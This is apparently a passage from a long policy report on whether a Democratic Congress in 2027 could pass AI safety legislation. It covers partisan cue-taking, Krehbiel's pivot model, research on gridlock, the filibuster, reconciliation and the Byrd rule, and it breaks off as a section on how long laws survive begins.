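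People also appear to follow their own party outside the laboratory. In *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, Nemčok, Wass and Vesa studied two welfare reforms in Finland. Citizens typically favor welfare programs, but voters' preferences shifted in response to reforms their own parties began. Finland has many parties, so its voters may be less inclined than Americans to treat one party's gain as another's loss.

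These studies give stronger evidence that people follow their own party than that they reject whatever the other party wants. The climate research is still a reason to worry, because it concerns a technical risk that Democrats came to own. If its findings apply to AI, frequent Democratic warnings could reduce Republican support for AI safety even if Republican leaders said little.

### When voters resist their party

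Party labels don't always decide what people think. Cohen expected them to matter less on issues that already have a settled meaning, such as abortion and capital punishment. Consistent with this, Tesler found that exposure to the news was perhaps the strongest predictor of climate skepticism among conservatives but had no influence on whether they rejected evolution. Many people probably have a religious view of evolution before they hear a politician mention it, but hardly anyone has a comparable view of AI audits.

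Strong feelings about the general subject may protect people less against party influence. Cohen's students cared about welfare but still followed their party on a particular plan. In the experiment that compared students by how much they said they knew about welfare, those who said they knew more responded to the party label just as much. Good arguments didn't help much either. Some versions of the job-training report included scientific evidence that the program worked. Students rated those arguments as equally strong with or without the label, but the label affected their support as much as it did when the report left out the evidence.

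More recent research is somewhat more encouraging. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes a study in which Ryan McKay and a colleague at Royal Holloway, University of London, found that clear information about a policy made people less likely to let party signals determine their opinions. Urging them to think harder had no measurable effect. That fits Cohen's experiments, in which students read carefully and still followed their party. The benefit of clear information is harder to reconcile with his experiments, because his students were also given the policy details.

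The effect may depend partly on how much room a policy leaves for interpretation. In Cohen's last experiment, the party label changed how students imagined the jobs and training, which the report described loosely. It did not change their dislike of the requirement that welfare recipients take part, which left little to imagine, although students who knew that Democrats opposed the program mentioned the requirement more often. If the same holds for AI, opponents would find it harder to redefine a duty to report accidents within 15 days than a duty to meet "safety standards" that an agency has yet to write.

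Direct experience may also limit how much party leaders can sway voters. Most Republicans oppose a data center in their own community even though Trump champions the industry, and they can judge the noise, the land use and the electricity bills for themselves. But experience doesn't always prevent a partisan gap, since one opened over COVID while people were catching it. Few voters will ever see a safety test of an AI model, so their views on testing are likely to depend more on what politicians tell them.

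Republican sponsors could therefore add more to an AI safety bill than their own votes. In Cohen's first experiment, students rated a plan more highly when its supporters seemed to be acting against their party's usual leanings. When Republicans were the supporters, the generous plan scored 4.94 and the strict one 3.70. The equivalent difference for Democratic supporters was smaller and could have been due to chance. Cohen had not predicted this result, and one of his explanations is that people trust politicians who argue against their expected bias. If Democrats already owned the issue, a Republican senator who sponsored an audit bill might gain some of that trust, but a Democratic sponsor could not.

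## Do polarized parties pass fewer major laws?

Congress leaves more major issues unresolved when its parties are polarized, but it still passes major laws, most of them with votes from both parties. Political scientists disagree about how bad the gridlock is, largely because they measure it differently.

### Why a majority often isn't enough

In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), the political scientist Keith Krehbiel argues that gridlock is normal even when one party controls both Congress and the White House. A bill with a bare majority can still fail because it may lack the votes to end a filibuster or override a veto. In his model, parties play no role. Each legislator's preferred policy is a point on a line, and the legislator votes for the bill or the existing policy, whichever is closer to that point.

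A hypothetical Senate of ten members, with no House, is deciding how strict AI safety rules should be, from 0 (no rules) to 100 (the strictest anyone wants). Six votes end a filibuster and seven override a veto. The president wants no rules and vetoes any bill that would make the rules stricter. The table gives the level each senator would choose, first with the parties close together and then far apart.

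| | Four Republicans | Six Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Parties close together | 20, 30, 40, 45 | 50, 55, 60, 65, 70, 80 |
| Parties far apart | 5, 10, 15, 20 | 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 |

Suppose the parties are close and the existing rules are at 30. Democrats propose a bill at 55. All six Democrats prefer it to the existing rules, and so does the Republican at 45, who is 10 points from the bill and 15 from the existing rules. That makes seven votes, enough to override the veto. This Republican is the veto pivot, the senator whose vote decides whether an override succeeds.

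If the existing rules are at 50 instead, nobody can change them. The Republican at 45 won't vote for stricter rules, so Democrats can't override the veto. The president would sign a bill to weaken the rules, but its supporters would need six votes to end a filibuster. The sixth would have to come from the Democrat at 55, who doesn't want weaker rules. This senator is the filibuster pivot. Policies between the two pivots, here from 45 to 55, can't be changed, and political scientists call that range the gridlock interval.

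When the parties move apart, the pivots move to 20 and 80. Rules at 30 are now stuck too, even though six of the ten senators want them to be at least 75. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides explain that Congress's productivity in the model depends on the width of the interval between the pivots. The distance between the parties matters only if it moves the pivots. If the other three Republicans moved further from the center and the one at 45 stayed put, the interval would be as narrow as before.

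Even a polarized Senate can change an extreme policy. If there were no rules, the Republican at 20 would prefer any bill below 40 to having none, so Democrats could pass a law at 39 over the president's veto. That law would be about half as strict as the mildest Democrat wanted. AI safety in December 2026 is roughly in this position because there is so little federal law to replace. The comparison is imperfect because a senator would also weigh a federal bill against the state laws already in force.

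In Krehbiel's model, senators care only about policy. If real senators also care about who gets the credit, as Lee's research on presidents suggests, the Republican at 45 might reject a bill he prefers because passing it would help Democrats. Democratic ownership of AI safety would then have the same effect as moving him away from the center.

### Counting laws and counting failures

In *Divided We Govern* (1991), David Mayhew found that Congress passed about as many important laws when different parties controlled Congress and the White House as when one party controlled both. He listed the important laws from 1946 to 1990, using first judgments from the time and then the later verdicts of policy specialists. Krehbiel's model helped to explain this surprising result.

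Howell, Adler and colleagues challenged this result with similar data in *Divided Government and the Legislative Productivity of Congress, 1945-94*. They argued that Mayhew had combined sets of laws that followed different trends. They sorted all 17,663 public laws from the period into four levels of significance and found that divided government did reduce the number of landmark laws.

Sarah Binder's more basic objection was that a list of laws leaves out the issues Congress failed to resolve. If one Congress resolves 12 of 20 major issues and another resolves 12 of 40, their counts are the same, even though the second leaves 70% of its agenda unresolved, compared with 40% for the first.

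Binder measured the agenda using unsigned New York Times editorials, counting an issue as salient if the paper ran at least four on it during a two-year Congress. She then checked news coverage and congressional documents to see whether Congress and the president had acted on it. *Polarized We Govern?* (Binder 2014) extended this record to cover 1947 to 2012. Deadlock rose over that period, and Congress left almost three-quarters of the salient issues unresolved in both 1999–2000 and 2011–12.

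The 2009–10 Congress rates differently under the two methods. Democrats controlled both chambers and the presidency and passed a stimulus, health care reform and new financial regulation. Judged by its major laws, this was one of the most productive Congresses since the 1960s. By Binder's measure, it did much better than the next Congress but fell far short of the 1960s record, because it left immigration, gun control, global warming and other major issues unresolved. Mayhew later studied what happened to presidents' main proposals, including those that failed, and he too found that unified government helped.

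Binder found more deadlock when the parties were further apart and had fewer moderates. Disagreement between the House and Senate also increased deadlock, even when one party controlled both. Once she added the Congresses after 2000, the effect of divided government was no longer statistically significant, mainly because Republicans left 60% of the salient issues on the agenda unresolved in 2003–04 while controlling Congress and the presidency. Binder suspects that minority parties' growing use of the filibuster has made unified control less valuable.

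Binder's evidence on polarization covers only 33 Congresses, and other things changed as polarization did. Since about 1980 the parties have competed more closely for control of Congress, which gives a minority party more reason to refuse a compromise and wait for the next election. Binder also can't tell how much of the distance between the parties comes from disagreement about policy and how much from politicians supporting their own party.

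Binder's measure also has weaknesses. One newspaper's editors chose the issues it counts, and an issue left unresolved in one Congress can count as a failure again in the next. The measure also counts weak laws as successes. One example is the 2012 renewal of highway programs, which lasted only two years because Congress could not agree on how to fund a normal six-year bill. Binder therefore thinks her figure for 2011–12 understates the deadlock.

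Congress now combines many measures in a single bill, so it can pass fewer laws without doing less. Laws passed in the 1950s averaged 2.3 pages, compared with 29 pages for those passed in the first 14 months of the 2021–22 Congress (Roll Call 2022). *Congress as Problem Solver* (Curry and Lee 2026) reports that Congress enacted more total text in 2019–20, and again in 2021–22, than ever before. But many of those pages paid for COVID relief or funded the government, which Congress has to do every year, so they are weak evidence of whether Congress can regulate a new industry.

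### How majority parties get their laws passed

For *The Limits of Party* (2020), James Curry and Frances Lee listed what each congressional majority said it wanted to do, using its leaders' opening speeches and the bills given low numbers, such as H.R. 1, that each chamber reserves for its leaders' priorities. They then tracked what happened to each item.

Curry and Lee's 2026 update covers 312 priorities from 1985 to 2024. Just under half of them (152) led to a new law, and for these they recorded how the majority had won.

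| How the majority succeeded | Share of successes |
|---|---|
| Made a partisan proposal, then dropped contentious parts to win minority votes | 54% |
| Sought broad support from the start | 33% |
| Combined its own priorities with some of the minority's | 8% |
| Passed its proposal over strong minority opposition, without significant concessions | 14% |

Of the successes, 78% had the support of a majority of the opposing party in at least one chamber, and 83% had the backing of at least one of its top leaders. The shares add up to more than 100% because some laws fit more than one description. Curry and Lee count only seven clear party-line victories since 2009, all under one-party control of both chambers and the presidency, which Democrats will not have in 2027.

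These results weaken the case against one-party ownership, because laws usually began as partisan proposals. A majority party can make an issue its priority, introduce a bill that the other side dislikes and still end up with a bipartisan law. But it usually has to give up some of what its own supporters liked about the bill. If Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act followed this pattern, Democrats would start by proposing a power to pause a model and might end up with reporting and audits instead.

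The figures do not show that seeking minority support makes a law more likely to pass. When a majority can't pass a bill alone, any bill that passes will have minority votes, whatever strategy its sponsors chose. Comparing the strategies would also require knowing how many of the failed bills had sought broad support from the start.

In an essay for the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Curry and Lee argue that a majority party today will probably find it impossible to win over only the few minority members it needs to pass a bill. Bills generally pass by large bipartisan margins or not at all. If they are right, Democrats should not expect to end a filibuster in 2027 by winning exactly the four outside votes they need. They may need the Republican leadership to accept a bill, or at least to stop opposing it.

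### Why majority parties fail

In *One Obstacle among Many*, Curry and Lee (2022) examined 284 majority-party priorities from 1985 to 2020. Parties failed to pass any law on 43% of their priorities under unified government and 51% under divided government, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Unified control mattered more for what the laws contained. Parties got most of what they wanted on 35% of their priorities under unified government and 15% under divided government. They won partial victories on 22% and 34%, respectively.

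The filibuster accounted for a third of the failures under unified government. In the other two-thirds, the majority party's own members could not agree. In 1993–94, for example, Democrats held both chambers and the presidency, and health care reform was their top priority. Nearly all Republicans opposed it, but Democrats were also divided over whether to require employers to pay for their workers' coverage and whether to cap premiums. Neither chamber voted on a comprehensive bill.

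Under divided government, the opposing party blocked 57% of the priorities that failed, and the other 43% failed because of disagreement within the majority. Democrats still lack a common position on AI safety, so a bill combining all their proposals could fail before any Republican had to vote on it.

Curry and Lee may underestimate how much the other party contributes to these failures. They blamed the filibuster only when senators used it or when news reports said the majority had given up because it expected one. But leaders sometimes drop a bill because they know it can't get 60 votes, and if nobody reports the reason, the failure looks like disagreement within the party.

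Their results are also closer to Binder's than their more optimistic view of Congress suggests. The share of priorities on which majorities got nothing showed a small but statistically significant rise between 1985 and 2020. Congress can pass a lot of legislation, most of it bipartisan, and still leave more of the parties' main goals unmet.

### Cosponsors from the other party

Individual legislators also seem to benefit from working with the other party. *The Bipartisan Path to Effective Lawmaking* (Harbridge-Yong, Volden and Wiseman, 2022) studied members of both chambers from 1973 to 2016. It compared the share of each member's cosponsors (colleagues who sign on to a bill) who came from the opposing party with a score for how far the member's bills got, which gave more weight to important bills. Members who attracted a larger share of cosponsors from the other party were much more successful,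 even after the researchers accounted for seniority and committee chairmanships.

*Are Bipartisan Lawmakers More Effective?* (2021), an earlier working paper by the same researchers, found that bipartisanship especially helped bills in committee and on the floor. Members who cosponsored the other party's bills also attracted more cosponsors from that party, according to Vanderbilt University (2023). A Democrat who wants Republican cosponsors for an audit bill might therefore start by supporting a Republican bill on something else.

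But uncontroversial bills attract cosponsors from both parties and also pass easily, so part of the connection may come from the kinds of bills these members write. A senator who tries to give officials power over the largest AI companies will probably have fewer Republican cosponsors than one who proposes a research program, however friendly either senator is. Laurel Harbridge-Yong also points out that some legislators, particularly conservatives who want smaller government, can benefit when Congress does nothing. Offering them a share of the credit for a new law would not change their minds.

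### Does Congress agree more easily when few people are watching?

In 2021 Matthew Yglesias and Simon Bazelon argued in the newsletter Slow Boring that Congress passes bipartisan laws because the public is not paying attention. Their name for this idea, "Secret Congress", became popular. They argued that when an issue gets a lot of attention, the party out of power worries that a popular law will help the president, and its members fear primary challengers who will accuse them of helping the enemy. An obscure bill does not look like a victory for anyone. They therefore advise activists who lack the votes to win alone to keep their issue from looking partisan.

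Their evidence is a list of laws that passed with little publicity, including a rewrite of federal education policy in 2015 and a ban on plastic microbeads in cosmetics. A list of successes can't show that obscurity helps bills pass, because it leaves out the obscure bills that failed. As the student journal Brown Political Review suggests, reporters may have ignored these bills because they were uncontroversial to begin with.

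Some more systematic research supports the theory. The Niskanen Center describes research by John Lovett, who found that media coverage draws ordinary members into a debate that party leaders would otherwise control. Their involvement attracts more coverage and makes the bill harder to pass. Mary Layton Atkinson found that reporters concentrate on partisan fights and legislative tactics, which makes the public less supportive of changing policy. Lee's finding that presidents divide the Senate also fits the theory.

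By contrast, Binder found that from 1947 to 2012 Congress left unresolved about 54% of the issues the Times had mentioned in only one editorial, but about 43% of those it had mentioned in five or more. The difference is within the margin of error, so it doesn't prove that publicity helps, but it gives no sign that publicity hurts. Binder attributes the pattern to minor issues having few champions in Congress. Her data aren't a perfect test, since even her least prominent issues had appeared in a Times editorial, and many of the cases date from before the parties were so polarized.

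Curry and Lee's record is a bigger problem for the theory. Yglesias and Bazelon wrote that when Congress acts on a prominent issue, it does so nearly along party lines. But the issues that party leaders name as top priorities are usually prominent, and most of the resulting laws in Curry and Lee's record had broad support from both parties. The 2021 infrastructure law passed the Senate with votes from both parties after months of news coverage.

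The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that publicity can make a bill harder to pass when it turns the bill into a contest between the parties. But donors have more influence over House votes when other news distracts the public, according to *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention* (2024). After the midterms, AI safety may already be too prominent for a quiet deal, though smaller measures, such as the budget of the federal office that tests models, could still pass without much notice.

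### Predicting what happens to a single issue

Binder's model predicts how much of its agenda a Congress will leave unresolved, but not which issues. In 2001–02, Congress acted on all eight salient issues that arose from the September 11 attacks, for example by passing the Patriot Act, but deadlocked on just under half of the others. The parties were equally polarized in both cases. A serious AI disaster might produce the same urgency, though the Hugging Face break-in has not yet led to a federal safety law.

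Curry and Lee's failure rates are a rough starting point, but they apply to issues that party leaders have made a priority. Jeffries did not include AI among the issues he named after the election, so an AI safety bill may be more likely to fail than the average priority they studied. Their cases of divided government also include parties that controlled only one chamber, while Democrats will control both.

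Krehbiel's model would give a more specific answer if anyone knew where the pivotal senators stood on AI. Their general voting records are a poor guide, because AI does not divide politicians neatly from left to right, as the alliance of Sanders and Bannon shows. Negotiators can also change what a bill covers, which the model cannot represent because it places all policies on a single line.

They did so after Trump tried to overturn the 2020 election, an intensely partisan subject. Members of both parties agreed that the law on counting electoral votes was dangerously vague, but many Democrats wanted to add voting rights or campaign finance reform. Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, limited their bill to counting electoral votes. House Democrats passed a broader version that most Republicans rejected as an attack on Trump. The final law kept the Senate's structure,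 with some changes to satisfy Democrats, and passed in December 2022 as part of a spending package.

None of these studies compares the same bill with and without a party that owns the issue, so they can't isolate how Democratic ownership would affect AI safety legislation. They do suggest watching whether Democrats in 2027 can agree on a bill and then drop its most contentious parts to win Republican votes, since majority parties have most often passed laws this way.

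## How much AI regulation could one party get through the Senate?

With 56 senators, Democrats could probably get a tax on AI computing and money for safety testing through the Senate without Republican votes. They probably couldn't pass audits, licensing or a power to halt a model that way, because the budget procedure that lets a majority act alone excludes most rules about how companies must behave. In 2027 and 2028, even the taxes and spending would need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

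### Ending debate

Senate Rule XXII requires the votes of three-fifths of "the Senators duly chosen and sworn" for cloture (quoted in Bondurant 2011, *The Senate Filibuster*). This counts every sitting senator, so with no vacancies the threshold is 60 votes, regardless of how many senators are present. An absent senator therefore helps a filibuster as much as one who votes no. After cloture, opponents can still use up to 30 more hours of debate before the final vote, which needs only a simple majority.

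A bill's opponents rarely have to hold the floor. They can vote against cloture and go home, and the bill never reaches a final vote (Greene, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, 2026). Democrats, then in the minority, used this power in 2026 after federal agents killed two American citizens in Minnesota. The Democrats refused to advance money for immigration enforcement without new limits on the agents. The Department of Homeland Security shut down on February 14 and was still closed two months later, according to KIOS's *Under pressure from President Trump, can the filibuster survive 2026?* (2026). By then Republicans were trying to fund the immigration agencies through reconciliation instead.

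### From budget resolution to final vote

Reconciliation bills avoid the filibuster because the law limits Senate debate on them to 20 hours, so ending debate doesn't take 60 votes. Congress created the procedure in 1974 to bring taxes and spending into line with its annual budget plan. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2022) describes two steps.

The House and Senate first agree on a budget resolution, a plan that does not go to the president. It instructs particular committees to change spending or revenue by set amounts. A resolution might, for example, require the Senate Finance Committee to raise $100 billion over ten years, and the committee would decide whether any of that came from AI companies.

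Each committee then sends its proposals to the Budget Committee, which combines them into one bill without changing their substance. After the 20 hours of debate, senators can still force votes on amendments, often through the night, in a session called a vote-a-rama. A simple majority can then pass the bill. Once both chambers have passed the same text, it goes to the president like any other bill.

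A majority gets few chances to use reconciliation. Between late 1985 and August 2022, 21 budget resolutions led to 23 reconciliation bills, so a party can usually expect one bill from each resolution. AI regulation would have to compete with other priorities for space in that bill. Bernie Sanders has already proposed using the next one to reverse cuts to Medicaid and food aid, lower the Medicare age to 55 and cover every child, according to Truthdig's *Veto This*.

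### The Byrd rule

In the early 1980s committees filled reconciliation bills with measures that had little to do with the budget. Senator Robert Byrd counted 122 of them in a single bill in 1985, and the Senate adopted his rule against them by 96 votes to 0. A provision breaks the Byrd rule if it meets any one of six descriptions:

- It does not change federal spending or revenue, or the terms on which the government spends or collects money.
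- It adds to spending or cuts revenue when the committee has missed its budget target.
- It falls outside the jurisdiction of the committee that submitted it.
- Its effect on the budget is "merely incidental" to its other purposes.
- It would increase the deficit in years after those the bill covers.
- It changes Social Security.

Any senator can object to a provision by raising a point of order. If the objection succeeds, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. Supporters can save the provision only by winning 60 votes to waive the rule. The Congressional Research Service counted 83 points of order up to August 2022, of which 73 succeeded at least in part. The Senate rejected 60 of 69 motions to waive, including 23 that had at least 51 votes.

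Those figures leave out most of the rule's influence, because the parties usually argue over provisions before the bill reaches the floor. Staff from both parties make their case to the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who advises on procedure, and sponsors rewrite or drop whatever she advises against. The presiding senator makes the formal ruling, and overturning it also takes 60 votes, so a presiding senator from the majority could ignore her advice. But that would let the majority put almost anything in a reconciliation bill, which comes close to abolishing the filibuster.

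A 2021 decision shows how hard the "merely incidental" test is to pass. Sanders tried to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour through a COVID relief bill. He argued that this was an economic measure, but the parliamentarian advised against it, as Truthout's *Van Hollen Says Democrats Must Pursue Filibuster Reform to Raise Minimum Wage* recounts. A higher minimum wage would have changed federal spending and revenue, but mainly as a side effect of telling employers what to pay. Sanders offered it anyway as an amendment, and the motion to waive the Byrd rule failed 42 to 58. At least eight of the 50 senators in the Democratic caucus must have voted against the waiver, so the rule was probably not the only obstacle.

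A clearer example is from 2022, when Democrats' climate and health bill included a cap on what patients with private insurance pay for insulin. A motion to keep that cap won 57 votes, at least seven from Republicans, but still failed. The bill's cap for Medicare patients survived because the government pays for Medicare. An AI audit requirement looks much more like the private insurance cap, because it would regulate dealings between private companies.

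### Which AI proposals might qualify

The table applies the six tests to the main AI proposals. Its entries are judgments, not rulings, and a bill's exact wording could change any of them.

| Proposal | Could it pass through reconciliation? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on computing | Probably | It raises revenue |
| Money for the federal testing center | Probably | It is federal spending |
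| Conditions on grants | Probably, if tied to new money | They set the terms of federal spending |
| Mandatory audits | Probably not | Companies would bear the duty and the cost |
| Licensing | Probably not | Fees would be incidental to the power to refuse a license |
| Developer liability | Probably not | Damages pass between private parties |
| Power to halt a model | Almost certainly not | It has no budgetary purpose |

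Taxes are the easiest kind of AI regulation for one party to pass. According to National Law Review, leading Democrats on the tax committees already want to tax AI and data centers, partly by rolling back a rule that lets companies deduct the cost of new equipment immediately. A tax on computing might slow the largest training runs a little, but a company that paid it could still train any model it wanted.

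Funding for the testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would be subject to the limit on later deficits. Congress could fund the center for ten years and then let the money run out. A permanent increase would need matching savings or revenue in the same title, or main division, of the bill. The funding would pay for more testers but wouldn't require any company to give them access.

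In 2005 the Senate struck a negligence standard for hospitals and doctors treating Medicaid patients from a reconciliation bill, because the standard's budgetary effects were merely incidental. If a liability rule tied to a federal health program failed, a general right to sue AI developers would probably fail too. Senators also struck two requirements for reports to Congress because they changed neither spending nor revenue. Mandatory incident reports from AI companies would face the same objection.

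Democrats could try to disguise a rule as a tax. For example, they might tax all large AI developers and exempt those that pass an independent audit. The tax would raise real money, but opponents would say that its purpose was to force audits and that the revenue was incidental. The result would be hard to predict, and a tax high enough to make every developer get an audit would raise little revenue, which would support the opponents' argument.

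Grant conditions are more promising because the Byrd rule expressly allows changes to the terms on which the government spends money. But a condition binds only those who accept the money. States might change their laws for a large enough grant, while an AI company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could decline one.

### The 2025 attempt to block state AI laws

In 2025, Republicans tried to use a grant condition to stop AI regulation. The House version of Trump's tax and spending bill contained a ten-year ban on enforcing most state and local AI laws. A flat ban would probably have broken the Byrd rule, according to Inside Global Tech (2025), so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Commerce Committee, rewrote it as a condition on grant money.

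Cruz's committee released its text on June 5. According to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*, it tied the ban to $500 million in new money for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, a $42.45 billion federal fund for extending internet access. States that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws for ten years. A later draft called this a "temporary pause" and set aside $25 million for agreements on AI infrastructure. People familiar with the talks told Axios (2025) that the $25 million helped the text pass the parliamentarian's review. The Congressional Budget Office could now attribute a small budget effect to parts of the section.

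The parliamentarian cleared the plan on June 21, but the parties disagreed about what she had cleared. Cruz said a state that kept its AI laws would lose only its share of the new $500 million. Democrats said it could lose its share of the whole $42.45 billion. She reopened her review a few days later. Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reported that on June 27 Senate Democrats announced her final advice, which was that the pause complied with the Byrd rule only if its conditions applied to the new money. Cruz treated the same advice as a victory, saying "The issue is settled" in the Senate Commerce Committee's press release *ICYMI*, which also listed support from the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers.

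Some lawyers thought it was far from settled. *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025) argued that courts would most likely read the text as covering all $42.45 billion. Arnold and Bullock also thought the wording would let AI companies enforce the pause themselves, for instance by citing it as a defense when a state sued them. In their view, a grant could properly be conditioned on a state's promise not to enforce its AI laws, but not on a new legal right for companies outside the grant.

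Political opposition defeated the plan before these questions were resolved. Forty state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states opposed it, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Senator Marsha Blackburn feared it would undermine state laws on privacy and children's online safety. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the pause to five years and exempted certain state laws. She abandoned the deal during the vote-a-rama and joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in an amendment to remove the provision entirely. According to Axios (2025), Cruz said he regretted the lack of an agreement and offered to accept the amendment by voice vote, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. The Senate voted 99–1 for the amendment early on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. The bill then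 passed the Senate 51–50 without the pause and became law on July 4.

The margin exaggerates the opposition. Cruz voted to remove his own provision, and other senators who favored it probably also saw no reason to vote for it once it was going to fail. But the episode does show that four Republicans could have defeated the pause if every Democrat opposed it, and that Cruz could not be sure of preventing this.

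Cruz got a national AI policy with tiny budgetary effects through the parliamentarian's Byrd rule review by writing it as a condition of a grant, even though a minimum wage with large budgetary effects had failed that review. To do so, he had to replace a ban that applied to every state with one that a state could escape by refusing the money. A Democratic majority could use the same method to reward states for adopting audit laws, but any state could likewise refuse the money.

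### The votes in 2027

The new Senate meets on January 3 with 56 Democrats, according to *Senate Democrats reelect Schumer as leader, turning back Van Hollen challenge* (Smith and Worcester, 2026). That leaves 44 Republicans. If all 100 senators vote, the main thresholds are as follows.

| Step | Votes needed | Position of the 56 Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a reconciliation bill | 51 | Can lose five |
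| Change how the filibuster works by setting a precedent | 51 | Can lose five |
| End debate on an ordinary bill | 60 | Need four Republicans |
| Waive the Byrd rule | 60 | Need four Republicans |
| Override a veto | 67 | Need eleven Republicans |

Democrats need 51 votes rather than 50 because Vice President Vance would break a tie against them. Republican absences would make it easier to override a veto but not to invoke cloture, because only the override threshold depends on how many senators vote. If four Republicans were absent, an override would take 64 votes, and Democrats would need eight of the remaining 40 Republicans instead of eleven of 44.

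Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get 60 votes in the Senate, but getting the 67 needed to override a Trump veto is much harder. To override him, Democrats would need one in four Republican senators and about one in six House Republicans, so the Senate is likely to be the harder chamber.

Reconciliation doesn't get around this, because a president can veto a reconciliation bill like any other. By 2022, presidents had vetoed four such bills, in 1995, 1999, 2000 and 2016, all sent by a Republican Congress to a Democratic president. In 2027, a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president. Charles Schumer, who will again be majority leader, says Democrats will consider a partisan reconciliation bill, but Trump would probably veto it, according to Jewish Insider's *Schumer handily defeats Van Hollen in Senate majority leader race* (2026).

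The veto is therefore the main limit on a one-party AI law in 2027 and 2028, because any bill with the 67 votes to override one already has more than the 60 needed for cloture. In Krehbiel's model, the senator to persuade is the veto pivot. The filibuster would still block a bill that Trump was willing to sign but that fewer than four Republican senators supported, though that combination is unlikely.

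If a Democrat won the presidency in 2028 and the party kept a Senate majority of fewer than 60 seats, the new president would sign an audit law, but Republicans could filibuster it. Democrats could pass their computing tax and funding for testing alone, but would still need Republican votes for audits, licensing and a shutdown power.

In November, Trump predicted that he would veto what Democrats sent him for about a month and then start naming his terms, according to Shutt and Figueroa in *Schumer Defeats Van Hollen In Closed-Door Vote For US Senate Majority Leader*. The easiest place for such a bargain is a bill that the government can't do without, such as the annual defense bill, which a president is reluctant to veto. Wiblin wants to fund the testing center through such a bill. But these bills also need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats could not add AI rules to them on their own.

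### The dispute over the filibuster

Democrats could end the filibuster without any Republican votes, because 51 senators can set a new precedent that overrides existing practice. Democratic and Republican majorities have each used this step, usually called the "nuclear option", to end filibusters of nominees. It avoids formally amending the Senate's rules, which requires two-thirds of the senators voting to end debate on the change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Amending Senate Rules at the Start of a New Congress, 1953-1975*.

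Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland made the filibuster an issue in his campaign against Schumer for the leadership, which he lost 38 to 12 on December 1. He calls the present rule undemocratic because 41 senators can block a bill. Elizabeth Warren wants to put popular bills to a vote first and remove the filibuster if Republicans block them. James Talarico says the majority has a right to govern, and the progressive group Indivisible wants the filibuster ended on the first day of the session, according to Anews' *As US Democrats look to next era, the veto and the filibuster* (2026).

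John Fetterman of Pennsylvania, who once supported ending the filibuster, now openly opposes doing so and praises Joe Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema, the two Democrats who refused to weaken it in 2022. Two holdouts were enough then because the party had only 50 seats, but it would now take six. Schumer has not committed himself, though after winning he promised that the caucus would begin talks very soon and discuss the question "at great length."

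Some options stop short of abolishing the filibuster. Van Hollen has suggested a talking filibuster, in which opponents would have to stay on the floor and speak continuously. In a PBS interview reproduced in RealClearPolitics' *Van Hollen* (2026), he said the present rule lets a senator object by phone and go home. Skeptics such as the columnist Jamelle Bouie reply that the threat of a filibuster alone has killed many bills, so a talking version might change little. Michael Tomasky, the editor of The New Republic, would also lower the cloture threshold to 53 or 54. That would let 56 Democrats send Trump an audit bill with at least two votes to spare.

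Some Democrats would rather wait until 2029 to change the filibuster, because Trump might veto any bill they sent him before then. In The New Republic's *Why Now—Not 2028—Is the Right Time for Dems to Reform the Filibuster*, Tomasky argues that a change made under a Republican president would look less like a power grab, especially as Trump spent the spring urging Republicans to abolish the filibuster. He also doubts that a party used to delay would be bold enough to act later. Brian Schatz, the incoming Democratic whip, sees less value than Greg Casar does in passing bills that Trump is certain to veto. Casar wants to send Trump a bold bill every week, so that candidates can run on the vetoed bills in 2028 and a new president can sign them in 2029.

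The advantage of Casar's plan for AI safety is that writing and passing an audit bill would force Democrats to settle their differences over what it should contain. The drawback is that it would also put most Republican senators on record against audits two years before the bill could become law.

### What 51 votes can undo

The main argument for keeping the filibuster is that a Senate that can pass laws with 51 votes can also repeal them with 51. Knowing they will eventually be in the minority has restrained both parties. Even under heavy pressure from Trump in 2026, the Republican leader John Thune said he did not have the votes to change the rule. A Senate without a filibuster could also pass a flat ban on state AI laws as an ordinary bill, without tying it to broadband money or getting the parliamentarian's approval.

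Fifty-one hostile senators could not repeal a law by themselves, because repeal also requires the House and a president willing to sign. Keeping the filibuster would not guarantee the safety of Democrats' laws either, since a future Republican majority could abolish it whenever 51 of its members agreed. Thune's failure to find 51 votes is some evidence that restraint can hold, but it comes from one Congress and one voter identification bill.

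The filibuster protects some parts of a law better than others. If an audit requirement passed with 60 votes, its opponents would need 60 to repeal it. But a later majority could use reconciliation to cancel a computing tax, or take back unspent money for the testing center, with only 51 votes. So the AI measures that Democrats could pass alone are also the easiest for Republicans to undo alone.

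## Are laws passed by one party repealed sooner?

Congress probably repeals party-line laws more often than bipartisan ones, but only one of the four main studies examined how the parties had voted on a law, and it doesn't prove that the vote caused the difference. Congress rarely repeals a major law of either kind. Whether a law survives seems to depend more on which party later wins power, how united that party is, and who has come to rely on the law by then.

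### How researchers measure survival

A law can lose force in several ways. Congress repeals it by passing another law that cancels all or part of it. Congress amends it by changing its text, which can make it stronger or weaker. A program terminates when the government stops running it, even if the law behind it has not been repealed. Congress can also underfund a program, as Haselswerdt (2014) points out in *The Lifespan of a Tax Break*. If Congress passed an AI audit law, later striking out the audit requirement would clearly be a repeal, but narrowing it to fewer companies or no longer paying the officials who read the audits might not count as one.

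Congress has had more time to repeal old laws than new ones, so a simple count would make recent laws look safer than they are. Researchers get around this with survival analysis, which epidemiologists use to study how long patients live with a disease. Its basic measure is the hazard rate, the share of laws still in force at the start of a period that Congress repeals during it. For example:

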